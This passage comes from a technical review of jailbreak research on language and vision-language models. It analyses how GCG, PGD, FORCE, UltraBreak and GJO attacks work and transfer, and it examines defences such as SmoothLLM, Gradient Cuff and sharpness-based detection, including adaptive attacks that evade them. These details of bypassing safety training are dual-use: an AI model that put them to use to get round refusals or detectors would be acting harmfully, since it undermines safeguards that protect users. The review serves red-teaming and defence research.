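The scale of the plots weakens this conclusion. The main curves run from 0 to 1, as they do for images. In an appendix, the unscaled averages are plotted on an axis from about 3,500 to 5,000, so they fell by at most about 30%, whereas the image attacks ended near zero. Even for the hand-picked examples, the axis starts at about 3,000. The plots suggest that each curve was scaled so that its lowest value became 0. If so, a language-model curve that reaches 0 shows only that curvature fell somewhat, and not that it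 almost vanished as it did for images.

Averaging can also hide a large change at a single token. The paper does not define "per token", but the natural reading is an average over the tokens of the target reply. Suppose the target has ten tokens and the attack changes only the first, whose confidence term goes from 0.02 to 0.50 and back to 0.02, as in the two-token example. If the other nine stay at 0.30, the average goes from 0.272 to 0.320 and back. The average rises by only 18%, even though the term rises 25-fold at the token that decides between refusal and compliance.

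Averaging over 100 requests also blurs the curve. Some attacks cross the boundary at step 10, some at step 80 and some never, so the average can decline slowly even if curvature drops abruptly in every successful attack. The slow decline on Vicuna may just reflect a growing share of requests on which the attack has succeeded.

The plotted values also seem thousands of times too small. The last layer of these models has about 131 million weights. If a typical weight is around 0.01, their squares add up to about 13,000, and multiplying by the squared length of the features should give a relative sharpness in the millions. The plotted values may leave out the weight factor or include some other scaling, which would not change the shape of one model's curve.

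The curves can show when sharpness rises or falls within one model. They don't establish that Llama-2 is sharper than Vicuna in absolute terms, because the models' weights and features may differ in size and the main plots don't show the units. The curves also can't be used to compare language models with image classifiers.

### Weak attacks or unfinished ones

Walter and colleagues offer two explanations for the missing valleys. Text is discrete, which makes the available attacks weak, and the models "have been aligned, i.e., adversarially trained", which would account for their resemblance to the defended image networks.

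The second explanation uses the term too broadly. Ordinary safety training mostly uses harmful requests written as normal text, and a model can learn to refuse those without training on optimised suffixes. Vicuna is also a poor example of a defended model. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025) uses it as a test model partly because its safety alignment is only mediocre.

A simpler explanation is that GCG had not finished. The weights w in the formula for relative sharpness are constant during an attack, so only the confidence term and the length of the features can change. The three chat models share the Llama architecture, which rescales the features to a fixed average size just before the last layer and then multiplies each one by a learned constant, so the length can vary only modestly. Nearly all of the change in the curves should therefore come from the model's uncertainty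 about the next token.

This allows a rough estimate of how low the target loss must be before an attack can look flat. The table assumes every target token has the same probability p. The confidence term is smallest when one other token has all the remaining probability, and largest when many tokens share it.

| Mean loss per token | p | Confidence term, one rival | Confidence term, many rivals |
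|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

An attack that stalls at a loss of 0.5 must look sharp under this assumption. The average losses were probably about that size, since the appendix plots them on an axis marked at 0.5 and 1. The image attacks went much further past the boundary. Their loss on the true label reached 40 or more, so the networks gave that label a probability of less than 10⁻¹⁷.

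The order of the models also fits. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, 500 steps of GCG succeeded on nearly every request for Vicuna but only about half for Llama-2. After 100 steps, many of the attacks on Llama-2 would still have been approaching the peak or stuck near it.

High loss doesn't always mean high sharpness, however. If the first of ten tokens has a loss of 5 and the rest have none, the mean is again 0.5, but relative sharpness is close to zero because the model puts nearly all its probability on a refusal at the first token and on the target token at each of the others. For the Llama-2 curves to stay high, the model must have spread its probability over multiple tokens at several positions.

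The two accounts overlap, since a discrete input and a weak search can both keep the loss high. They differ over what is left to explain once the loss is known. If alignment had its own effect on the geometry, an aligned model should be sharper than an unaligned one at equal confidence. At the last layer, the formula almost rules this out. Plotting sharpness against the confidence term, with one point per step, would test this, and GCG already computes the probabilities needed.

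*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* also links flatness to confidence. It averages a model's task success over random changes to the weights and shows that this average becomes insensitive to further weight changes as accuracy approaches 1. Accuracy under noise is not the same as the probability a model gives to its next token, so this result supports the link more loosely than it may appear to.

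### Later versions and a stronger attack

Walter and colleagues limited the 2026 version of their study, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR, to image models. In the October 2025 preprint of that version, they explain that they did so because image models have established attacks and image inputs are smooth. They reprint the language-model curves in the appendix without discussing them. The language-model result therefore rests on the 2024 preprint, which their project page lists as a technical report, and on 100 short attacks per model.

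An obvious follow-up would be to track relative sharpness during a continuous attack on the same models, since such attacks reach a far lower loss than GCG. The result is largely predictable from the argument above. Any attack that brings the target loss close to zero makes the model assign each target token a probability near one, so relative sharpness must also fall close to zero. Walter and colleagues' hypothesis that stronger attacks would reach the valley is probably right, but confirming it would reveal little about safety training.

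Other measures of flatness are more informative here because the formula doesn't determine their values in advance. *FORCE* (Lin, Paren and colleagues, 2025) attacked LLaVA-v1.5-7B, which accepts images and whose language part derives from Vicuna-7B. The attack used PGD on the pixels, with a limit of 32/255 and a short compliant opening as the target, and reached a loss of almost zero. Relative sharpness at the last layer should be tiny at that point, though *FORCE* did not measure it.

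Lin and colleagues found that the loss rose sharply around the attack. Moving the pixels by 0.03 in the direction of steepest increase raised the loss above 0.28, enough to make the attack fail. Changing the model's weights by only 0.0002 also made it fail. An attack can therefore be in a flat region according to the last-layer trace but a sharp one according to these two tests, even though one of them also varies the weights. The trace describes average curvature in one layer, while Lin and colleagues changed weights throughout the model and followed the loss over a finite distance.

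Two details weaken this result. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.03 is about a quarter of what the attack was allowed, and it was made in nearly the worst possible direction. Also, a loss of 0.28, summed over the target as in the paper's formula, still gives the compliant opening a probability of 76%. The attack's failure at that point is as much evidence that the target loss is a weak proxy for success as it is evidence about the landscape.

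Lin and colleagues also blended the features of an attacked image with those of a natural image, one layer at a time. At layer 31, near the output, the attack still worked with 40% natural features. At layer 11, it worked only when more than 90% of the features came from the attacked image, and 30% natural features pushed the loss past 1.2. Flatness near the output coincided with fragility in earlier layers, the kind of mismatch to worry about when the last-layer argument fails for transformers.

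"Flat" has yet another meaning in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (February 2026). Its plots of the usual target loss over possible images contain large flat areas where the attack has barely begun and the optimiser has difficulty making progress. These areas obstruct the attacker, unlike the uncanny valley, where a successful attack ends.

### Sharpness as a jailbreak detector

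In 2024, Walter and colleagues proposed detecting attacks by their relative sharpness, which takes little compute to measure and doesn't require knowing the right answer. They suggested that strong attacks on image models should be easy to spot because they lie in unusually flat regions, and that jailbreaks should be detectable because most of them lie in sharp ones.

There is some evidence that curvature can help detect adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, a single threshold on sharpness separated clean from adversarial images with an average accuracy of 92% for the WideResNet. Walter reports in slides that a decision tree using several Hessian-based features reached 95% on a balanced set of clean and attacked images, and that this is how the group first found the uncanny valley. Walter and colleagues call the threshold result preliminary and left a comparison with other detectors to future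 work.

These accuracies would be less useful in practice, where attacks are rare. If one input in 1,000 is an attack and the detector misclassifies 5% of attacks and 5% of harmless inputs, only about one alarm in 54 is a real attack.

An attacker who knows about the threshold can also avoid it by stopping the attack when sharpness has fallen from its peak back to its starting value. By then the model already mislabels the image, but the image's sharpness is ordinary. Walter and colleagues say that running the attack for longer makes it easier to detect.

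No detection experiment supports the jailbreak half, which also conflicts with the rest of the paper. If stronger attacks on language models reach flat regions, as Walter and colleagues expect, a detector that flags sharpness will miss the strongest ones. Flagging both extremes of curvature would catch more attacks but also more ordinary prompts, since models often predict the next word with very high confidence.

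Harmless prompts can also be sharp. The confidence term measures uncertainty of any kind, and a requested story can begin with many different words. With ten equally likely first words, the term is 0.9, compared with 0.5 for a model that is equally likely to refuse or comply. Walter and colleagues plotted no harmless prompts, so there is no baseline for the jailbreaks. The signal seems small in their curves, because the average over a whole attack stays within a factor of about 1.4. They also seem to have measured sharpness on the attacker's target reply, which a defender would not know.

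Other geometric signals may do better. *Gradient Cuff* (2024) uses the slope of a refusal loss instead of curvature in the weights. Sapenov and Sapenov (2026), in *The Adversarial Conditioning Paradox*, found that attacked texts made the last layer of a fine-tuned BERT, a small text classifier, respond much more strongly to changes in some directions than in others. The effect appeared with three families of attack, but not in layers 1 to 9 or in the model before fine-tuning. Attacks on classifiers often stop as soon as the label flips, so the signal may partly reflect closeness to the decision boundary. Unlike aligned language models, BERT also does not write answers or refuse requests.

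A serious test of a sharpness detector would need harmless prompts, several models and attackers who try to evade it. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (June 2026) ran this kind of test on a different detector, based on how a prompt's internal activations relate to those of harmless prompts from layer to layer. The adaptive attacks added an evasion term to the usual jailbreak loss, for instance one that pulled the activations towards those of harmless prompts, and ran for 1,000 rounds of optimisation. At most 19% of attempts both jailbroke the model and escaped detection. The attackers could not follow gradients through the detector, so they optimised substitutes for it. A search that queried the detector directly might well evade it more often.

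## Perturbation and transfer tests on finished attacks

Researchers can also test the region around a working attack directly, by changing something and checking whether the attack still works. They have changed the characters in suffixes, the pixels in images, the harmful requests and the models under attack, sometimes by adding noise to the weights. These tests don't require second derivatives, but most record only whether the attack still succeeds, not how its loss changes.

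### Scrambled suffixes and a majority vote

Robey and colleagues started with GCG suffixes that succeeded on 98% of requests on Vicuna and 51% on Llama-2. They altered each suffix by inserting random characters, replacing scattered characters, or replacing a run of consecutive characters. The fall to below 1% after altering 10% of the characters occurred with only some of these edits. (The paper's text credits insertions and runs with this result, but a figure caption credits scattered replacements.)

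Replacing a tenth of a suffix's characters can damage much more than a tenth of its tokens. The suffixes for Llama-2 averaged 95 characters. If such a suffix has the usual 20 tokens, replacing nine random characters damages seven or eight of them, and the model may also split the altered text into tokens differently. The attacks therefore failed after losing more than a third of their tokens, so this test provides little evidence about the effect of changing a single token.

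The defence that Robey and colleagues built on this fragility, SmoothLLM, has three steps:

1. Make N copies of the whole prompt, each with q% of its characters altered at random.
2. Run the model on every copy and have a judge decide which responses are jailbreaks.
3. If more than half are jailbreaks, return one of those responses. Otherwise, return one of the others.

Suppose a single altered copy defeats the attack with probability α, independently of the other copies. The defence then succeeds with probability

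Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With α = 0.7 and five copies, the chances that exactly three, four or five copies defeat the attack are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168. They add up to 0.84, so the vote does better than a single copy.

Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely. If α is 0.4, a majority of five defeats the attack only 32% of the time. An average α over many suffixes can also mislead. If α is 0.95 for half of them and 0.45 for the rest, the average is 0.7, but the vote succeeds on nearly all of the first half and only 41% of the second, for an overall rate of 70%, no better than with one copy.

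To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assumed that suffixes are k-unstable, which means that the attack fails exactly when at least k characters of the suffix differ from the original. Suppose the prompt has m characters, of which s are in the suffix, and each copy alters M of them. The chance that i alterations land in the suffix is

C(s, i) × C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M)

Summing this over all i ≥ k gives α, apart from a small correction for random replacements that happen to pick the original character. (The published formula has M in place of the first s, so its probabilities don't add up to 1.) The table applies the corrected formula to the average Llama-2 prompt, with m = 168 and s = 95, and to ten copies.

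| k | α, q = 5% | Defence succeeds, q = 5% | α, q = 10% | Defence succeeds, q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | > 0.999 | > 0.999 | > 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.99 | > 0.999 |
| 8 | 0.008 | < 0.001 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The guarantee depends heavily on k, which a defender facing a new attack doesn't know. The assumption is also unrealistically strict, because some characters surely matter more than others. A probabilistic version is easy to write down. If each altered character in the suffix breaks the attack with probability b, and nine of them are altered, then

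α = 1 − (1 − b)⁹

With b = 0.1, α is 0.61 and a majority vote of five stops the attack 70% of the time. With b = 0.05, α falls to 0.37 and the vote stops the attack only 27% of the time. An attacker therefore needs only a suffix for which b is below about 0.07, even if some edits break it.

### How well the vote works in practice

With more than six copies and scattered replacements, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to below 1% on both models. With two copies, the attack must succeed on both, because ties count in the defender's favour. At q = 10%, it still did so on 13.9% of requests on Vicuna. The attack must therefore succeed on a single altered copy at least that often, which is hard to reconcile with the rates below 1% for altered suffixes. The judge may explain part of the gap, since Robey and colleagues note that it sometimes counts a complaint about "unrelated words and symbols"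 as a jailbreak.

Attacks written in ordinary language are much less fragile than GCG suffixes. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request until the target complies. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only halved it on Vicuna and GPT-4. A persuasive paragraph still makes sense with a few typos, so the fragility of GCG suffixes can't be a general property of jailbreaks.

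The defence also requires extra computation, running the model up to about 20 times per prompt. Robey and colleagues compare this with the roughly 256,000 queries that GCG needs to find a suffix. But an attacker can reuse a suffix once it is found, while the defender has to repeat the extra runs for every prompt, including harmless ones. Scrambling also makes harmless prompts harder to understand. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, Llama-2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with only 5% of the characters altered. *Gradient Cuff* reports a worse result on MMLU, where Llama-2 with SmoothLLM scored 27.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

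Robey and colleagues suggest avoiding this loss by answering the original prompt whenever at least one copy yields a harmless response. As described, this would undo the defence. The scrambled copies of a GCG attack mostly produce refusals, which count as harmless, so the model would answer the intact attack. The paper reports similar robustness with this variant, so the implementation presumably differs from the description.

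The SmoothLLM paper also tested an adaptive attack. GCG can't compute gradients through SmoothLLM's random edits and vote, so the attack optimised suffixes against a differentiable substitute that averages over changes to tokens. These suffixes did no better against SmoothLLM than ordinary ones. This is weak evidence of robustness, because a search often fails through its own limitations rather than the model's robustness, as GCG did against prompt-injection defences.

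### The slope of the refusal loss

*Gradient Cuff* uses changes around a prompt to decide whether the prompt is an attack. It defines a refusal loss,

φ(x) = 1 − (probability that the model refuses prompt x)

which it estimates by sampling ten replies and searching them for refusal phrases. If more than half are refusals, the defence rejects the prompt. Otherwise, it adds the same random vector to every token's embedding, samples ten more replies and records how much φ changed. It does this for ten random vectors, combines the changes into an estimated gradient, and rejects the prompt if the gradient is longer than a threshold. The threshold is set so that the defence refuses at most 5% of a collection of harmless prompts. One decision can take 110 replies.

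The table gives refusal rates in per cent. The attacks are GCG, PAIR, two other automated attacks, and two simple disguises (translation and Base64 encoding).

| Test used | Llama-2, attacks | Llama-2, harmless | Vicuna, attacks | Vicuna, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of φ only | 69.8 | 1.2 | 29.6 | 0.8 |
| Value and slope | 88.3 | 2.2 | 74.3 | 3.4 |

The slope test adds a lot, especially on Vicuna. SmoothLLM refused 76.3% of the same attacks on Llama-2 and 41.3% on Vicuna.

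It is less clear that the second test measures slope. If the model refuses an attack 30% of the time, an estimate of φ from ten replies has a standard error of about 0.14. The method divides the difference between two such estimates by a step size of 0.02, so each measured slope would typically be off by about 10 even if φ were flat. A harmless prompt that the model never refuses gives a measured slope of zero. The test may therefore mainly detect prompts on which the model wavers between refusing and complying, much as relative sharpness does. It could still be a good detector, and repeating the measurement with many more replies would show how much of the signal comes from the landscape.

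The steps are also long. In 4,096 dimensions, each random vector has a length of about 1.3, which is also the length of a typical token embedding in the model Zhang and colleagues attacked. So even without sampling noise, the test would compare fairly distant points rather than measure a local slope.

The paper also reports adaptive attacks, which were designed to evade the detector. An adaptive version of PAIR cut the refusal rate on Vicuna from 69.4% to 35.6%. Adaptive GCG barely changed the results on either model. The largest drop on Llama-2 was from 95.0% to 89.8%, with an attack called TAP. As with SmoothLLM, the most successful attack was written in ordinary language. The defence's own designers ran these tests, and they had less reason than an outsider to keep improving the attack.

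### Attack images that break easily

The images that Lin and colleagues optimised against LLaVA-v1.5-7B stopped working after tiny changes to the pixels or the model's weights, and were most sensitive to changes in early-layer features. Blends of two different attacks' features also failed in early layers, but they still worked in late layers, so both attacks lay in one connected region there.

Lin and colleagues also examined which level of visual detail the attacks relied on. They used a Fourier transform to split the attacked image into ten bands, from broad shapes (low frequencies) to fine texture (high frequencies), then removed one band at a time and measured the target loss. After 150 to 250 steps, removing low frequencies weakened the attack most. By step 350, removing some higher bands weakened it more than removing the next lower band, and by step 750, removing the third-highest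 band alone made the attack fail.

Over the same period, the loss fell from 0.075 at step 300 to 0.007 at step 900, which raised the probability of the compliant opening only from about 93% to 99%. This looks like overfitting, in which the search refines details that matter only for one model.

Lin and colleagues added two terms to PGD to find attacks that work on other models, and called the result FORCE. The first term samples ten images near the current attack and favours a neighbourhood where these images also have low target loss, even though their early-layer features differ from the attack's. The second shrinks any frequency band that has more influence than the next lower band.

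The attack images were made on LLaVA-v1.5-7B and tested on other models with 100 harmful requests. The table shows how many requests an attack succeeded on, first when the attacker could try 100 different images and then when only one was allowed.

| Target model | PGD, 100 images | FORCE, 100 images | PGD, one image | FORCE, one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 84 | 92 | 53 | 55 |
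| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 61 | 69 | 26 | 26 |
| Idefics3-8B | 53 | 64 | 36 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

FORCE helps on most targets, but the gains are modest. The paper reports an average relative improvement of 70% on the three commercial models, which amounts to at most three more successes per 100 requests on any of its benchmarks.

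The highest success rate was on InstructBLIP, whose language model, like that of LLaVA-v1.5, comes from Vicuna-7B. Text attacks show a similar pattern. GCG suffixes optimised on Mistral-7B succeeded on 74% of requests to LLaVA-v1.6, which is built on Mistral, and on at most 53% of requests to the other targets. Sharing a base language model therefore seems to matter a good deal for transfer, regardless of the landscape's shape.

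### Did flatness improve the transfer?

Lin and colleagues attribute the gains to flatter regions, but their experiments don't isolate the effect of flatness. The closest thing in FORCE to a direct search for flatness is the term that rewards success on nearby images. On Idefics3, that term alone raised the number of successes from 53 to 55 out of 100 requests. Rescaling the frequencies alone raised it to 59, and the two together raised it to 64.

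DI-FGSM, an older technique that randomly resizes and pads the image during the search, achieved 62 successes on Idefics3 and matched FORCE's 92 on InstructBLIP. It has no term for early-layer features or frequencies, but it favours attacks that keep working when the image changes, so its success is compatible with a different kind of flatness.

The paper shows that FORCE images are less sensitive to feature blending and to the loss of high frequencies, the properties FORCE optimises, but it doesn't repeat the original pixel and weight tests on them. FORCE images still worked under random noise, with 62 successes on Idefics3 under uniform noise as large as the attack itself, compared with 64 without noise. There is no matching test for ordinary PGD images, which might also have worked under random noise, because it is much less damaging than the near-worst-case pixel changes that made them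 fail.

Treating another model as a slightly perturbed copy of the first is also hard to justify. Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA differ in architecture and training data, and no small change to the weights of one would produce the other. An attack's loss could change very little when LLaVA's weights are perturbed, even if the attack relies on features that Qwen2.5-VL lacks.

### Smoother losses

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* changes the loss itself. Its method, UltraBreak, replaces the usual cross-entropy loss, which rewards only the exact target tokens, with one based on meaning. At each position t, it averages all token embeddings, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them, to obtain an expected embedding μₜ. The semantic loss is

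1 − cos(μₜ, eₜ)

averaged over positions, where eₜ is a weighted mixture of the embeddings of the current and later target tokens. A model that puts its probability on words similar to the target can therefore score well without matching it.

The paper compares the two losses by plotting them on a 30 × 30 grid of images around a partly optimised attack. The cross-entropy surface fluctuates sharply and has scattered low points, while the semantic surface is smoother and its low points are clustered. A temperature setting controls how widely eₜ spreads over later tokens. At zero temperature, the semantic surface is about as spiky as the cross-entropy one. Very high temperatures make it smoother overall but also produce sharper minima, so a surface that is easy to search does not necessarily lead to a flat solution.

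Part of this difference comes from the loss formulas. If the probability of the target token falls from 0.01 to 0.000001, cross-entropy rises from 4.6 to 13.8, but the token's share of the expected embedding only falls from 1% to almost nothing. The semantic loss never exceeds 2, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit. The same model and images can therefore produce a rugged surface under cross-entropy and a smooth one under the semantic loss. A smoother loss can help the optimiser, but it doesn't by itself make the finished attack more robust.

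UltraBreak also constrains the image by randomly rotating, scaling and moving it during the search, and by penalising abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. The table gives the average success rate (%) without each part, measured on four models that were not used to make the image.

| Version | SafeBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 71.8 | 57.6 |
| Cross-entropy instead of semantic loss | 55.8 | 40.2 |
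| No constraints on the image | 52.0 | 29.9 |
| Text prompt without the image | 40.8 | 25.5 |

Both parts help, but the constraints help more, even though they make the loss surface spikier, according to the paper. If transfer depended mainly on the smoothness of the plotted surface, the constraints should have reduced it. A better explanation is that, to transfer, an attack has to be robust to changes that resemble the differences between models. Rotating and moving an image leaves its large shapes recognisable, and with the constraints in place, the optimised images developed patterns that look like text. Different models have learned to read text in images, so they are likely to respond similarly to such patterns.

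The last row also shows how much the text prompt contributes. With a prompt that tells the model how to begin its answer, LLaVA-v1.6 complied with 92% of SafeBench requests without any attack image, so a high success rate on that model is weak evidence that an image transfers.

### Loosening the target for text attacks

*Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had already found that a less rigid target improves the transfer of text attacks. They argue that the usual target loss imposes two unnecessary constraints. It requires a particular opening that the model might not use even when it complies, and it penalises harmless variations later in the target, such as an extra line break. Their method, GJO, which Xiao compared with TACS, puts the desired opening in the prompt as an instruction and computes the loss on only the first two tokens of the target. It also places the optimised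 text before the request instead of after it.

All the prompts that jailbreak a model form its feasible region. An attack found on one model transfers to another if it lies where their feasible regions overlap. An overly specific target confines the search to a small part of the first model's region, which may contain few prompts that work on other models.

Prompts were optimised on 20 HarmBench requests and tested on 200. With Llama-3-8B as the source, the success rate on that model rose from 31.5% to 85.2%, and the average over seven other models rose from 18.4% to 50.3%. That average was 14.1% without the instruction about how to begin and 44.8% without the other change, so nearly all of the gain in transfer came from the instruction. The success rate was close to 88% on Qwen2 and Vicuna, but only 21.0% on Llama-2 and 13.5% on GPT-4.

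The instruction makes the improvement harder to interpret, because the other models receive it too, and telling a model how to begin its answer is an old manual jailbreak. The main comparisons don't test the instruction without the optimised text, so they can't show how much of the improvement comes from a better search. UltraBreak's text-only results suggest that this control matters.

Yang and colleagues' argument is about the location and size of the region where attacks succeed, whereas flatness describes how the loss changes around one point. Attacks in a larger region may also tend to be flatter, since a typical point there has more room around it, but testing this would require editing the finished prompts.

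### Moving away from refusal

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for properties that predict transfer. For each of four models, they ran GCG with 100 random seeds on each of 100 harmful requests. They then tested every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 results per model.

Their main measurements use the refusal direction v, the difference between a model's average internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Earlier work had shown that adding this vector makes a model refuse harmless requests and that subtracting it reduces refusals of harmful ones. If a is the activation for a request alone and a′ the activation with the suffix added, the three measurements are:

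- refusal connectivity: a·v, how strongly the request alone points towards refusal;
- suffix push: a·v − a′·v, how far the suffix moves the activation away from refusal;
- orthogonal shift: the length of the part of a′ − a at right angles to v.

Suffix push was the most consistent predictor of success. In a regression that included suffix push, refusal connectivity and orthogonal shift, an increase of one standard deviation in suffix push multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen2.5-3B, 32 on Vicuna, 37 on Llama-2 and 3 on Llama-3.2-1B. On Vicuna, refusal connectivity had a larger effect than suffix push, but it lowered the odds. Orthogonal shift had a smaller effect, raising the odds on some models and lowering them on others. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation.

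Suffix push still predicted whether attacks transferred from Llama-3.2 to Qwen. Too few attacks transferred in the other direction to find any significant predictor.

This is somewhat circular because the push includes the model's activation after it reads the suffix, just before it answers, which probably already reflects whether the model will refuse. Ball and colleagues therefore also intervened by adding a reward for push to GCG's loss on Llama-3.2. The transfer rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings but fell below the original rate at the highest settings. A reward for orthogonal shift raised it from 1.5% to 2.7%, in far fewer tests. The effect seems real but small compared with the regression coefficients.

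Suffix push measures how far an attack moves the model, not how flat the loss is where the attack ends. But a large push can produce both flatness and transfer. Suppose a model complies whenever its log-odds of complying, z, are above zero, and one suffix brings z to 1 while another brings it to 5. If a new request or model lowers z by 2, only the second attack still works. The loss is also flatter at z = 5 because the model is more confident there. Across many suffixes, flatness would then correlate with transfer even if it had no effect on transfer. The same could be true of the uncanny valley, where attacks end with the model confidently wrong.

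### Drowning out the request

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied why some suffixes work on many requests. They optimised 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma-2-2B, each for a single request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of these, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

They traced the attack to the few fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's message, just before the model starts to answer. When they stopped these tokens from attending to the suffix, the attack almost always failed. For most suffixes, the attack usually failed even when the answer already began with a compliant opening, so the suffix does more than produce the opening that GCG optimises for. Copying the attention output at these tokens from a successful attack into a failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed.

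To measure how much each part of the prompt contributes, they compute a dominance score at the last of these tokens. If Y is the total output of the attention layer and Y_T the part that comes from a set of tokens T, the score is

(Y_T · Y) / ‖Y‖²

The tokens' scores add up to 1. GCG suffixes scored at least 1.5 times as high as other kinds of suffix, including handwritten jailbreaks, and in some layers they supplied nearly all of the output and the harmful request almost none. Higher-scoring suffixes worked on more requests.

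Ben-Tov and colleagues then tested whether this mechanism is causal. Rewarding dominance during the search made suffixes up to five times more universal without extra computation. Suppressing it in the model at least halved the attacks' success rate, with little loss of general ability.

This result comes closer to flatness than the others on text, but it concerns changes to the request. If the request contributes almost nothing to the model's state before it answers, replacing it with another request should change the outcome very little. The attack is then flat with respect to the request, which is close to what universality means. It could still be sharp with respect to the suffix, because a suffix that supplies nearly all of the output may fail if a few of its tokens change. Scrambling suffixes of known universality would show whether the most universal ones also survive more edits.

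## Maps of model weights around safety training

Researchers can also keep the prompts fixed and change the model's weights in small steps. If the model keeps refusing harmful requests, its safety is flat in that region of weight space. The resulting maps are directly relevant to fine-tuning, which often weakens refusals even when the new training data are harmless, and only indirectly relevant to jailbreaks.

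### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, introduced these maps for aligned language models. From the original weights θ, they moved a distance α in a direction d and measured safety again:

f(α) = S(θ + αd)

Here S is the attack success rate on 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, sent without any jailbreak. To get a random direction d, they drew a random number for each weight, then rescaled each layer of d to the length of the same layer in θ. Setting α = 0.1 changes every layer by 10% of its length. This makes maps of different models easier to compare, since rescaling a whole layer no longer stretches the map. To compare two models, they set d to the difference between the models' weights, so that α = 0 gives one model and α = 1 the other.

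Peng and colleagues changed the weights of chat versions of Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models stayed as safe as they were originally until the weights had moved a certain distance, and then safety collapsed almost in a single step. The researchers called the region where safety held steady the safety basin. It was wider for Llama-2 with 13 billion parameters than for Llama-2 with 7 billion.

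The judge searched for refusal phrases, so it counted gibberish as a successful attack. In one direction, Llama-2 produced gibberish at α = −0.5 and α = 0.5. At −0.25 it wrote fluent instructions in reply to a harmful request. At 0.25 it still refused but could no longer do a simple sum. The model therefore loses safety in some places while remaining fluent, but the outer parts of the map show a broken model. Scoring with LlamaGuard 2, a safety classifier, gave a similar basin shape.

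Peng and colleagues summarized each map with a score called VISAGE, the average of 100 − ASR for α between −0.5 and 0.5, excluding points where the ASR is 100%. Taken literally, this definition removes most of the effect of a basin's width. If no attacks succeed inside a basin and all succeed outside it, the score is 100 whether the basin extends to α = ±0.1 or ±0.3. If the average included every point, the scores would be 20 and 60.

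VISAGE is a score meant to predict how badly fine-tuning will damage a model. Llama-2 scored 85.3 and Vicuna 73.3. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, their attack success rates were 85.2% and 89.2%, and with 100 examples they were 95.4% and 96.7%. The model with the higher score had the lower rates, as predicted, but there are only two models and the gaps are small. Another table in the VISAGE paper gives the same Vicuna model a score of 77.4, so differences of a few points may be noise. The score also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. Removing it cut an early Mistral model's score from 74.1 to 20.8 with no change to the weights.

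### Stored jailbreaks on perturbed models

Peng and colleagues then replaced the plain requests with stored jailbreak prompts that GCG and PAIR had produced against the original models. Only six were available for Llama-2, and four worked on the original model, a success rate of 67%. The prompts succeeded far less often on some models a short distance away in weight space. Vicuna was similarly sensitive to small weight changes when tested on its own set of prompts.

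With six prompts, each one accounts for almost 17 percentage points. There is also a selection effect, because the attacks were optimised, and the prompts chosen, for success on one exact set of weights. Most changes to the weights should therefore make the attacks less effective, even if the perturbed models are no safer in general. A fair test would run a new attack on each perturbed model.

Models kept refusing plain requests under random weight changes that defeated some jailbreaks, which suggests that those jailbreaks had succeeded only by a small margin. Peng and colleagues mention perturbing the weights before each response as a naive defence, a weight-space analogue of SmoothLLM, but add that an attacker could optimise one prompt against the original and several perturbed models together.

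### Random noise, worst directions and fine-tuning

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* extended the maps to other abilities. It measured general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusals in instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. For each random map, it added normally distributed noise to every weight without adjusting for layer size.

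All four abilities had flat floors, though the one for coding was less flat. On Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score stayed at exactly 1 up to a noise level of 0.001, and the mathematics and knowledge scores did not change up to 0.0015. The coding score slipped from 0.88 to 0.74 at 0.004 and fell to zero at 0.006. Among six sizes of Qwen2.5, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, had no clear basin, while the 32-billion-parameter model's basin was nearly twice as large as the 7-billion-parameter model's. The paper's conclusion that larger models resist jailbreaks better is inferred from its theory, not tested by attacking the models.

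Peng and colleagues found no basin for general knowledge and concluded that basins were unique to safety. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape* attributes the disagreement to scoring, because a score based on likelihood changes gradually while a pass/fail score does not.

A few random directions might not represent a space with billions of dimensions, so the paper added a statistical test. It took 100,000 samples and used the Clopper–Pearson method, which turns a count of successes into a lower limit on the true proportion. The test gave 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions leave the safety score of Qwen2.5-7B unchanged at a noise level of 0.01. With that many samples, an observed share of about 90.3% would be enough to support this conclusion.

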